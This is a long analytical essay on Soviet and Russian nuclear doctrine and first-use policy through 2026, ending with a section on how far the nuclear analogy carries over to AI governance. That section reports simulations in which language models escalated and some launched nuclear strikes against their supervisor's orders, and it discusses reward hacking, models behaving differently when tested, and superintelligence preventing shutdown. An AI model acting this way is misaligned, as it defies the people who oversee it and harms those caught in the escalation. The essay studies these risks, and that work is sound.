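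Some of these ideas came from abroad. In 1982 an international commission under Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, published a report on "common security". One of its members was Georgy Arbatov, director of the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States. Soviet physicists in touch with American critics of SDI argued that Moscow could defeat a shield cheaply and did not need to build its own. Moscow had for decades treated inspection as licensed spying, but in 1986 an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, which compiled estimates of both arsenals, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site. This is the strongest case for learning in the history of the treaties, because the contacts, the people and the change in policy are all on record. It does not follow that Gorbachev would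 have kept the missiles without these contacts.

A structural theorist can reply that Gorbachev had no choice. The Soviet economy was stagnating, American technology was pulling ahead, and military spending was hindering reform. The INF deal was also reasonable on its merits, because the new American missiles could hit the Soviet Union and the SS-20s could not hit the United States. These pressures explain why Moscow wanted relief, but they do much less to explain why it sought relief through unequal cuts and foreign inspectors. The economy had also been stagnating under Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, yet in that period the Soviet Union walked out of the arms talks. A weakening power may also compete harder or wait for a better American president, as some Soviet officials would have preferred to do.

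Domestic politics contributed too. Milne describes new thinking partly as a tactic Gorbachev used to take control of security policy from the military bureaucracy. A doctrine that required fewer missiles was useful to a leader who needed to cut the military budget, though Gorbachev may also have believed in it.

In Milne's account, most Soviet leaders had lost hope of surviving a nuclear war before Gorbachev came to power. Research on the climatic effects of nuclear explosions reinforced this view, as did the Chernobyl accident in 1986, after he took office. Soviet leaders would therefore probably have recognised their vulnerability from the weapons themselves and the work of analysts, whoever was General Secretary. Gorbachev added the willingness to give up an advantage because of that vulnerability.

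Gorbachev and Reagan both wanted to escape the mutual vulnerability that McNamara had accepted. Both favoured disarmament, but Reagan also wanted a missile shield. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The two leaders came close to agreeing on something like this at Reykjavik, in Iceland, that October, but failed because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. Gorbachev then gave up his conditions one at a time. In February 1987 he separated the INF talks from SDI, and in September 1989 his government stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for a START treaty.

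### One treaty, two doctrines

In the preamble of START I, signed on 31 July 1991, both parties state an interest in strengthening strategic stability. Cameron argues that this shared language concealed the defeat of the Soviet idea of stability by the American one, since the treaty reduced the heavy missiles that Washington feared most and left accurate American weapons relatively free. His account fits the terms on heavy missiles and SDI, but it probably understates how much Moscow gained from a limit on American forces when it could no longer afford an arms race.

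Linton Brooks did not think the two sides had come to agree on the theory either, though he led the American delegation at the end of the START talks and had as much reason as anyone to claim that the treaty rested on a shared doctrine. In 2018, he and his colleagues described lasting differences between the two sides, including a disagreement over how far "stabilizing" forces lower the risk of nuclear war.

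A common doctrine might even have made agreement harder. Pietrzyk suggests that misunderstanding helped the détente of the early 1970s by hiding how much the two governments disagreed. If Nixon had known that Soviet missiles would soon threaten American silos, he might not have signed the 1972 agreements. This is speculation, but it fits how both sides behaved after 1972, when each accused the other of betraying a bargain they had never understood in the same way.

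Two governments can therefore sign the same treaty without sharing a doctrine. The ABM Treaty shows that in 1972 both governments preferred limits on missile defence to a race to build it. It also implies that each took the other's missiles seriously enough to give up some of its own freedom in exchange for those limits. The two governments did converge to that extent, and the technology they had in common explains most of it. In June 1991 the Soviet government declared that it might leave START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but Russia stayed in START I until it expired in 2009.

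## First use in Europe, and the reversal after 1991

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies had stronger conventional forces in Europe than NATO. NATO expected to lose a conventional war and said it might use nuclear weapons first, while Moscow promised in 1982 that it would not. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and within a few years Russia's conventional forces were much weaker than NATO's. If doctrine follows a country's position, Russia should then have started threatening first use and NATO should have lost interest in it, whereas neither should have changed much if doctrine follows inherited beliefs.

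The reversal was very large. In November 1988 NATO counted about 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe and 16,400 of its own, while the Pact's figures, published two months later, were 59,500 Pact tanks and 30,700 NATO tanks. By 2004 all of Moscow's 1988 Pact allies belonged to NATO, East Germany as part of a united Germany. The reversal is flawed as an experiment because Russia also acquired a new state and dropped its official ideology at the same time.

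### NATO's threat to go first

Hines recalls from his service in Germany that NATO exercises routinely assumed the Warsaw Pact would reach the Rhine within days. In these scenarios, NATO would then have to fire nuclear weapons first to avoid total defeat.

In the spring of 1982 McNamara and three other former American officials proposed that NATO give up first use. They thought NATO would first have to strengthen its conventional forces, so even these critics of first use accepted that the policy depended on the conventional balance. The West German government was among those that opposed the proposal. Five years earlier its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had warned that the SALT agreements neutralised the superpowers' long-range weapons and so made the Soviet advantage in Europe matter more.

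NATO was better at threatening a nuclear war than at preparing for one. Robert Kennedy (1981), an analyst at the US Army War College, reported in *Soviet Theater Nuclear Forces* that the US Army's staff college devoted 614 hours of its regular course to the nuclear battlefield in 1957–58, but only 16 by the late 1960s. Kennedy thought NATO was planning for the wrong war, since Soviet military books called nuclear weapons the decisive means of combat.

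One of his main sources was Colonel Sidorenko's *The Offensive*. Friedman and Gray had already warned that such books began as doctoral theses and often seemed written more to earn promotion than to state doctrine. By 1981 the Soviet General Staff was also planning for a conventional war.

### What the Soviet models showed

Until the 1970s the General Staff thought nuclear weapons would speed up an invasion of Western Europe. Its planners expected troops to advance 20 to 30 kilometres a day using only conventional weapons, and 40 to 50 after nuclear strikes.

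Vitalii Tsygichko's models of nuclear war in Europe contradicted this. He told Hines that in the early 1970s analysts simulated a battle between a Soviet front (a group of several armies) and the opposing NATO army group. To find out when nuclear strikes would seriously affect operations, they varied the share of available nuclear weapons that the two sides used. At only 2 percent, all operations stopped for two days while the surviving commanders worked out whether they could regroup. Overall, the modelling predicted that significant movement would stop for several days.

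The models predicted that using 20 to 25 percent of the nuclear weapons in Europe would completely destroy the main military formations. It would also put millions of tons of toxic material into the atmosphere and cause an ecological disaster. Even a successful Warsaw Pact strike on every NATO airfield would spread fallout to the Pact's own members and some Soviet territory.

These results depended partly on an assumption about how easily blast kills people. Soviet planners relied on tests with animals, especially dogs, and assumed that a pressure of 7 psi was enough to kill a person. American scientists put the average lethal threshold at 40 psi. Blast pressure in this range falls with roughly the square to the cube of the distance, so the Soviet figure makes the lethal area of the same weapon three to six times as large. A model using the American figure would probably have needed more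 than 2 percent to stop the armies, but the fallout would have been no less dangerous.

Tsygichko's group reported its findings to the head of the General Staff's operations directorate and prepared a five-page summary for Marshal Viktor Kulikov, then Chief of the General Staff. The General Staff accepted the findings and sent them to the Party's Central Committee, which rejected them and ordered the modernisation of nuclear forces in Europe to continue. The missile industry, which stood to gain from the modernisation, was well represented on the Central Committee's staff.

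### A conventional war under nuclear cover

The General Staff gradually adopted a new scheme of war phases from about 1976, which left room for a long conventional opening. By the early 1980s it thought that a whole war in Europe might remain conventional. William Scott, a former American air attaché in Moscow, wrote in *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988) that the older idea of a non-nuclear phase dated from the second half of the 1960s. But at that time Soviet planners expected the war to become nuclear after some days or weeks.

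General Danilevich's three-volume work set out the new plan, the Strategy of Deep Operations. Aircraft, conventional missiles and airborne troops would attack NATO's airfields, nuclear stores and command posts, a task that earlier plans had assigned to a mass nuclear strike. Ground forces would break through on narrow sectors, and fast armoured groups would pass through the gaps into NATO's rear. They had to capture most of NATO's battlefield nuclear weapons within the first few days, before the allied governments could agree to use them.

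The planners expected to lose up to half their tanks and outrun their supplies. Under optimistic assessments, their forces would still cover about 500 kilometres in five to seven days, or 70 to 100 kilometres a day, more than twice the highest speed the General Staff had previously expected from conventional forces. The plan may well not have worked, but it shows what the staff wanted.

The SS-20 was a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. It was supposed to keep NATO from using nuclear weapons. General Gelii Batenin, another of Hines's witnesses, called it an umbrella under which the army could contemplate a deep conventional attack. Tsygichko agreed that the build-up of nuclear forces in Europe was largely meant to make NATO less likely to use nuclear weapons first.

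Western analysts saw a different purpose. Kennedy quotes the French strategist Pierre Gallois, who thought the Soviet Union could use the SS-20 to destroy NATO's entire nuclear inventory in ten minutes. Both readings may be right, because a missile that could destroy NATO's weapons on the ground could also discourage NATO from using them. Batenin said every part of the strategy was in place by the spring of 1987. That December Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated the SS-20.

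Soviet doctrine followed the conventional balance, the nuclear balance, and what the staff had learned about nuclear weapons. The conventional balance alone doesn't fully explain it, because Moscow already had the larger army in the 1960s, when it planned for a massive nuclear war from the start. Conventional strength became useful only when Soviet nuclear forces could make NATO hesitate, and the models gave the staff another reason to avoid nuclear weapons.

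### The Soviet pledge

In June 1982 Brezhnev promised that the Soviet Union would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. He gave up little by promising this, since an army that expects to win without nuclear weapons has no reason to use them first. The pledge also embarrassed NATO, which could not make the same promise.

Scott gives a good reason to distrust such Soviet announcements. Until 1981, Soviet textbooks openly called the country's military doctrine offensive. After a Party congress that year, a new edition of one textbook called it defensive. A 1987 book for officers explained that only the political side of doctrine was defensive, so a war could be defensive by definition while the army attacked.

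In January 1975 *Military Thought*, the General Staff's restricted journal, told officers that they were "guided by instructions" not to use nuclear weapons first. This is better evidence for no first use than the public pledge because it came seven years earlier and was not written for foreigners. Hines finds the instructions more credible after Marshal Grechko, who had opposed waiting for an attack, died in 1976. General Gareev said the General Staff forbade exercises in which Soviet forces started a nuclear exchange. If NATO troops were about to overrun Soviet nuclear weapons, the standing procedure was to destroy the weapons rather than fire them.

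### What the East German records show

After unification, the German government obtained the records of the East German army, which had trained under Soviet command. The German Defence Ministry concluded in a report that nuclear weapons were an integral part of Warsaw Pact training and would have served mainly to break through NATO's defences. In many exercises of the late 1970s and early 1980s, Pact forces had practised using them in a surprise first strike or a counterstrike. The findings seemed to prove that the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first was a lie.

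The historian Beatrice Heuser, whose work Hines cites, read the same files and came to a different conclusion. The exercises invariably assumed that NATO would be the first to *prepare* for nuclear use. Pact commanders would detect the preparations and try to fire first. A list of launches from such an exercise would show the Warsaw Pact going first, though in the scenario it was responding to an attack it believed was about to happen. Burr and Savranskaya accept this explanation and say that the German ministry's reading confused a first strike with pre-emption.

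The explanation accounts convincingly for the records, but it gives less assurance that the Soviet Union would have kept its pledge. A missile fired pre-emptively would still land first, and its crew might have misread the signs of a NATO attack. The scenarios always made NATO the aggressor, so they cannot show what Soviet commanders would have done if their own offensive had failed and NATO had made no nuclear preparations. The East German files also mostly cover tactical training, whereas only the leaders in Moscow could authorise nuclear use.

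Friedman and Gray had predicted much of this in 1979. They thought a war might well begin with a conventional phase and that Soviet forces would pre-empt when they saw NATO preparing to use nuclear weapons. They called an understanding of strategic culture perhaps the most valuable guide to Soviet plans, so their success counts in favour of that approach. But they also cited military common sense as evidence, and it leads to the same forecast. An army massed for a breakthrough is an ideal nuclear target, so its commander will want to destroy the weapons aimed at it, whatever his country's history.

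### Russia adopts NATO's old position

Russia dropped the pledge less than two years after the Soviet Union ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Basic Provisions of the Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (1993) records that the Security Council discussed the new doctrine on 3 and 6 October 1993 and approved it on 2 November. On 4 October, between the two discussions, the army shelled the Russian parliament on President Boris Yeltsin's behalf. Yeltsin was indebted to the generals for this, which may have helped them get the doctrine they wanted.

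According to The Moscow Times' *Doctrine Under Dispute*, the doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack if the attacker had an agreement with a nuclear state or was acting jointly with one. Every non-nuclear member of NATO meets the first condition, as would any East European country that joined.

An editorial at the time, the Los Angeles Times' *New Hot Air After Old?*, dismissed Brezhnev's promise as "no more than hot air". It interpreted the change as a reminder of Russia's nuclear power when its conventional strength had declined dramatically. NATO had also relied on nuclear weapons to compensate for conventional weakness.

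Russia loosened its conditions for nuclear use further in 2000, a year after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days with aircraft and missiles that Russia could not match. The Arms Control Association's *Putin Signs New Military Doctrine, Fleshing Out Security Concept* reports that a 1997 policy document had allowed nuclear use only if the existence of the Russian Federation was at risk. The 2000 doctrine also allowed it in response to large conventional attacks in situations "critical to the national security" of the country. The drafters called the doctrine a document for "a transitional period", as translated in the Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine*.

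General Dvorkin, whom Hines had interviewed about Soviet planning, had worked on the Soviet side during the Cold War. In 2015 he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the later Russian wording in effect mirrored American, British and French principles from that period, which had also allowed a first nuclear strike.

### Limited strikes to end a war

A weaker country that threatens first use has to decide how many weapons to fire. Sokov's *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine* describes the doctrine's provisions on limited nuclear use as "a qualitatively new stage" in Russian thinking. The idea was that a few nuclear strikes might persuade a stronger enemy to stop a conventional attack. Danilevich had heard talk in 1992 of selective and warning strikes. NATO had planned similar strikes when it expected to lose a conventional war.

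Analysts still disagree about whether Russia adopted this as a plan. In Brooks and colleagues, Alexei Arbatov notes that a 2003 Defence Ministry document presented limited strikes as part of actual operational planning. Few people paid attention, because a war between Russia and NATO seemed unthinkable. The idea revived in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and several Russian analysts proposed adding it to the published doctrine. Military experts at a Defence Ministry institute later wrote that a first strike should be limited in order "not to embitter, but to sober the aggressor". If the aggressor continued, Russia would use more and larger weapons.

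But the official doctrine of December 2014 contained no such provision. It kept its predecessor's wording, which allowed a nuclear response to conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was under threat. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the American government nevertheless said Moscow believed that limited first use could end a war on Russian terms, an idea some Americans called "escalate to de-escalate". Critics replied that Washington had mistaken the proposals of Russian military writers for state policy. American analysts had made the same mistake with Soviet military books.

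Secret Russian military files provide some evidence for the American view. In February 2024 the Financial Times described files from 2008 to 2014, including training material, that listed possible conditions for using battlefield nuclear weapons. These ranged from an enemy landing on Russian territory to the loss of a fifth of the country's ballistic missile submarines. These thresholds are much lower than a threat to the existence of the state. However, Moscow did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, so meeting a condition probably allowed officers to ask for permission to fire but did not require them to fire.

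### From the 2020 principles to the end of 2026

In June 2020 Russia published a separate document on nuclear deterrence for the first time. The document, translated by CNA as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), keeps the condition about the existence of the state and says that in a conflict the policy aims to prevent escalation and end the fighting on terms acceptable to Russia. Americans who believed Russia had an "escalate to de-escalate" policy took this as confirmation, though most governments at war want to end the fighting on acceptable terms.

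During the war in Ukraine, Putin loosened the condition for using nuclear weapons. In September 2024 he previewed changes that officials from several ministries had worked on for a year (Liang and Mutalov, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*, 2024). He signed the new text on 19 November. It allows Russia to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or to those of Belarus (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, 2024, in English). Days before he signed it, news broke that Washington would let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* connects the revision with that decision, which Moscow had warned would change the nature of the conflict.

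The revision also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear one as a joint attack. This closely resembles the second case in the 1993 doctrine, now with Ukraine and the United States in mind. *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия* (Savenko, 2026), a Russian commentary on why the wider conditions have not led to nuclear use, points out that the text gives no measure of a critical threat, so the president decides each case.

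| Date | Moscow's condition for nuclear use against a conventional attack | Conventional position |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Never first | Stronger than NATO in Europe |
| 1993 | The attacker is allied with a nuclear state or acting jointly with one | Allies gone, army shrinking |
| 1997 | A threat to Russia's existence | Weaker still, after defeat in Chechnya |
| 2000 | A large attack in a situation critical to national security | Weak, with NATO's air power on display in Yugoslavia |
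| 2010, 2014 and 2020 | A threat to the existence of the state | Gradually rebuilding after 2008 |
| 2024 | A critical threat to sovereignty or territory, with Belarus included | Heavy losses in Ukraine |

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that would include China. Just after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

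The six months passed without serious talks. In July Gennady Gatilov, a Russian ambassador, complained that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to put stored warheads back on their missiles and convert some bombers to carry nuclear weapons again. A Russian state news site carried his remarks (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). In early August a Kommersant source said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything further. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

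On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration, which The National's *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026) prints in full. They agreed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

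Within days Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike, and he also spoke of keeping any response proportionate to the damage (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). If Medvedev was right, NATO and Ukraine had crossed Russia's threshold and Russia had still not used nuclear weapons. Savenko notes that Putin himself had called in October for avoiding their use.

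### A Russian idea of deterrence

Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of Russian strategy, thinks comparing thresholds misses what is distinctive about Russia. In *Cross-Domain Coercion* (2015) and *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2023), he argues that Russians use one concept for several activities that Western theory separates: discouraging an attack, forcing an opponent to back down, and controlling escalation after fighting has started. A single campaign combines nuclear threats, conventional force and informational pressure, and continues through peace and war without a clear break. The informational pressure includes both cyberattacks and efforts to shape what the enemy's leaders and public believe.

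Adamsky traces this to Russian strategic culture, especially a habit of treating problems as wholes and a long interest in manipulating an opponent's perceptions. He also points out that Russian experts developed their own deterrence theory only after the Cold War, because the Western theory had been suspect under Soviet ideology. On this view, Russia borrowed NATO's first-use policy but fitted it into its own way of applying pressure.

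Russian behaviour over Ukraine fits his description. On 24 February 2022 Putin announced the invasion and warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) likewise interprets Putin's more recent threats as attempts at bullying by a man who does not want a nuclear war.

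Podvig describes how the 2022 threats backfired. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to deplore the change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began citing the conditions in their own doctrine, which the war in Ukraine plainly did not meet. The published threshold had come to limit Russia's threats, which may be one reason Putin loosened it in 2024.

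It is harder to show that the combination is distinctively Russian. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted "integrated deterrence", which also combines nuclear, conventional, cyber and informational tools. Eisenhower and Nixon used nuclear threats to press opponents to settle wars. Adamsky could reply that the combination is a habit of mind for Russians but a recent policy for Americans. That may be true, but a habit of mind is difficult to observe apart from the policies it is supposed to explain. Johnston made this complaint about the first generation of writers on strategic culture.

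Arbatov also believes in a distinct Russian "nuclear mentality", but he describes a different one. He says Russians traditionally think that deterrence applies only in peacetime, and that if it fails, the armed forces carry out their missions as massively and effectively as they can. He sees a similar idea in Putin's 2015 remark about a rule he learned on the streets of Leningrad: "if a fight is inevitable, strike first".

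Arbatov's account implies that Russia would strike with everything it had, an attitude he says prevailed until at least the early 2000s. Adamsky's implies that Russia would apply limited pressure and keep trying to influence the enemy throughout the war. If both men are right, Russian officers changed their minds at about the time when conventional weakness gave them a reason to want small nuclear strikes.

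### How much the balance explains

The balance of forces explains the main change in Russian doctrine well. Moscow promised not to use nuclear weapons first when it expected to win a conventional war, and withdrew the promise soon after it could no longer expect to win. Arbatov found only two differences between Russia's policy and the American policy of 2010. The United States offered its allies nuclear protection against overwhelming conventional attack, while Russia did not. Russia was also ready to use nuclear weapons if it faced defeat in a large conventional war, which the United States did not expect to face.

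The change of state and the end of communism explain the reversal less well than they first appear to. Yeltsin's government was on better terms with the West than any Soviet government since 1945, so if hostility or ideology had governed nuclear doctrine, Moscow should have relaxed it in 1993, but it did the reverse. The General Staff was still full of Soviet-trained officers, so their professional education had not changed either. The break-up did bring Russia's western border much closer to Moscow, but this is another material reason to fear a conventional attack.

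Other countries in a similar position that did not change regime in 1991 provide a partial check. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker than India's, refuses to rule out first use, while India has a no-first-use policy. China is an exception, because it promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first even though both superpowers had far better-equipped forces. But it also had a huge army, enough territory to absorb an invasion, and hardly any nuclear weapons to threaten with.

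The conventional balance does not explain the details of Russia's declarations well. Moscow set a narrow condition for first use in 1997, when its army was in a terrible state, and returned to a narrow condition in 2010, when military reform had barely begun. The 2024 revision came after heavy losses, as the theory predicts, but its timing suggests Putin mainly wanted to frighten Ukraine's supporters.

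NATO came to rely less on nuclear weapons, but it did not renounce first use when it became the stronger side. In 1990 it declared nuclear weapons a last resort, and the United States reduced its nuclear weapons in Europe from about 7,000 in the 1970s to a few hundred at most. In 2016 the Obama administration considered a no-first-use policy, but Linton Brooks writes that virtually all the government's nuclear experts opposed it because it would weaken the allies' confidence in American protection.

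That is a practical reason, since the United States still had allies close to Russia, China and North Korea, but it may not be the only one. Brooks also observes that the Cold War shaped the attitudes of most of the American nuclear policy elite, many of whom came of age during it. In 1977 Snyder had described Soviet officers similarly, as people who kept believing what their profession had taught them after circumstances had changed. On the question of first use, his description fits the Americans better than the Russians.

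## How far the nuclear comparison carries over to AI

American and Soviet nuclear forces became similar under particular conditions. Each government could estimate what a nuclear war would do to its own country and could count the other's missiles. From about 1970, neither was far ahead. Both governments controlled their weapons, their scientists met each other, and they had 23 years between the first Soviet test and the ABM Treaty. If these conditions do not hold for advanced AI, a theory that explains the nuclear record may fail to predict how the United States and China will treat AI's risks.

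### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons

People who want to restrain AI and people who want to speed it up both draw on the nuclear comparison. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A year later a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the programme's purpose would be to race to *artificial general intelligence*, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

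*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first attempts to control nuclear technology in the 1940s. Others adapt deterrence theory, propose treaties and agencies, or borrow safety rules from nuclear power stations. A common example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international organisation would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and they expect China or any other rival to reject an AI agreement that does the same.

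Critics object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Private companies develop AI, inspectors would struggle to monitor software, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic competition and examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also thinks it is worth knowing if a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

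This is a reasonable defence of reading nuclear history, but it makes the analogy very hard to refute, because both similarities and differences count as lessons. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI governance, which probably left out some of the analogy's critics.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend the comparison on the narrower ground that nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust and checking each other's compliance when the stakes were very high. They are right about that, but they also write that nuclear policy evolved into mutual assured destruction in the 1960s, when both governments kept planning to fight a nuclear war. The difference matters because anyone who wants to copy the Cold War's stability needs to know how much of it came from a shared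 doctrine.

### Misuse, military accidents and loss of control

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. This danger resembles the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Two rivals can cooperate against it because neither wants third parties to have the means to do such harm. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated for this reason on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

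In a *military accident*, an AI system in a weapon or headquarters causes an attack or escalation that its government did not want. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Both studies were simulations using models that are now old, so they are poor evidence of how often a system in service would fail. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume that AI in nuclear command systems mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

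*Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, so a capable model may find an unintended way to earn the reward. When a model does behave well, its developers usually do not know why. It may also recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. Rendall and colleagues worry most about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, because by the time it misbehaved it might be able to prevent anyone from switching it off.

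Mutual vulnerability came from the rival's weapons. A country could lose control of its own AI without any act by its rival, and both countries might suffer. Suppose each runs an independent risk, p₁ and p₂, of a loss of control that would ruin both. The chance of at least one such disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If, for illustration, each country's risk is 10 percent, the combined risk is 19 percent. If one country finds a safety method that cuts its risk to 2 percent and keeps it secret, the combined risk falls to about 12 percent. If it shares the method and the rival adopts it, the combined risk falls to 4 percent. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to share safety methods, which it would never have for missile guidance.

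There is a nuclear precedent for this. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about *permissive action links*, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But Ding (2024), one of the works in Hatz's review, found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Sharing AI safety methods may well require the same, since explaining how to test a model can reveal how it works. Better safety methods could also tempt governments to deploy immature systems sooner, an effect that Stafford and colleagues (2022) found in a model of technology races. This could cancel some of the benefit in the example.

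### Which conditions hold for AI

Expert contact is the condition that carries over best to AI. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race in AI research, so American and Chinese researchers should find it easier to exchange ideas than the physicists of the 1960s did. An AI race would probably make these exchanges harder by encouraging secrecy.

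Governments agree much less about the harm AI could do than they did about the harm of nuclear war. Everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and American and Soviet analysts later produced similar estimates of the dead in a nuclear war. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot currently conceive. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger may be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They are right, but no staff officer could frighten a leader with casualty figures for such a danger, the way the General Staff frightened Brezhnev in 1972. Smaller AI failures may do more to persuade officials. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations from the summer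 of 2026, involving OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules.

A rival's AI is also harder to inspect than its missiles. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. No instrument can yet show, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, what an AI model would do in a crisis. Baker (2023) thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors concentrate on advanced chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. But chips give off no radiation, and once somebody steals or publishes a trained model, it can spread without any transfer of chips. Chip counts would also measure a country's capacity but not its purpose, the same problem American analysts had with Soviet missiles.

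Without good measurements, nobody can be sure whether the two countries have reached parity. Each might believe it was ahead and take risks in a crisis. Even parity may not be reassuring, since Stafford and colleagues found that technology races were especially dangerous when the competitors were closely matched. A small lead could also grow quickly if AI systems began improving their successors. But the lead might not last. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, and the philosopher Toby Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate.

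Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* as a substitute for mutual vulnerability. Each country would threaten to sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects to deter it from seeking dominance. This requires a clear warning that the rival is close to dominance and a form of sabotage that works. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over apparently harmless research. They think a government might take the risk if it could see that the rival's AI was improving itself rapidly, but by then it might be too late.

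Private ownership also weakens the comparison, though less than it seems. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023 that governments led nuclear development, while companies lead AI development. Company executives may care less about national security than officials do. But state ownership did not give Soviet leaders full control of their missile factories, and a sufficiently frightened American or Chinese government could take charge of its AI companies.

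Of these conditions, having enough time is the least likely to hold for AI. The median respondent in the 2023 survey gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, which would leave about as long as the superpowers took to reach the ABM Treaty. Expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and many experts now expect artificial general intelligence within a decade. Kissinger and Allison warned that the technology might change while diplomats were still negotiating over it.

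### China's nuclear forces as a second test

America's rival in AI is China, and a theory that worked for Moscow may not work for Beijing. China's nuclear history provides a separate test. For more than half a century China kept a small arsenal and promised never to use it first, and analysts explained this partly by culture. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), the early leaders wanted nuclear weapons to resist blackmail by the superpowers and had little interest in using them to fight a war. Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later, Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

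In 2019 China had about 290 warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had 600 in January 2025 and 620 a year later. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the U.S. Department of Defense put the total in the low 600s through 2024. It noted that production had slowed but still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. Since 2020 China has built 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles in three northern desert fields, and it is building 30 more elsewhere for liquid-fuelled ones. It now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

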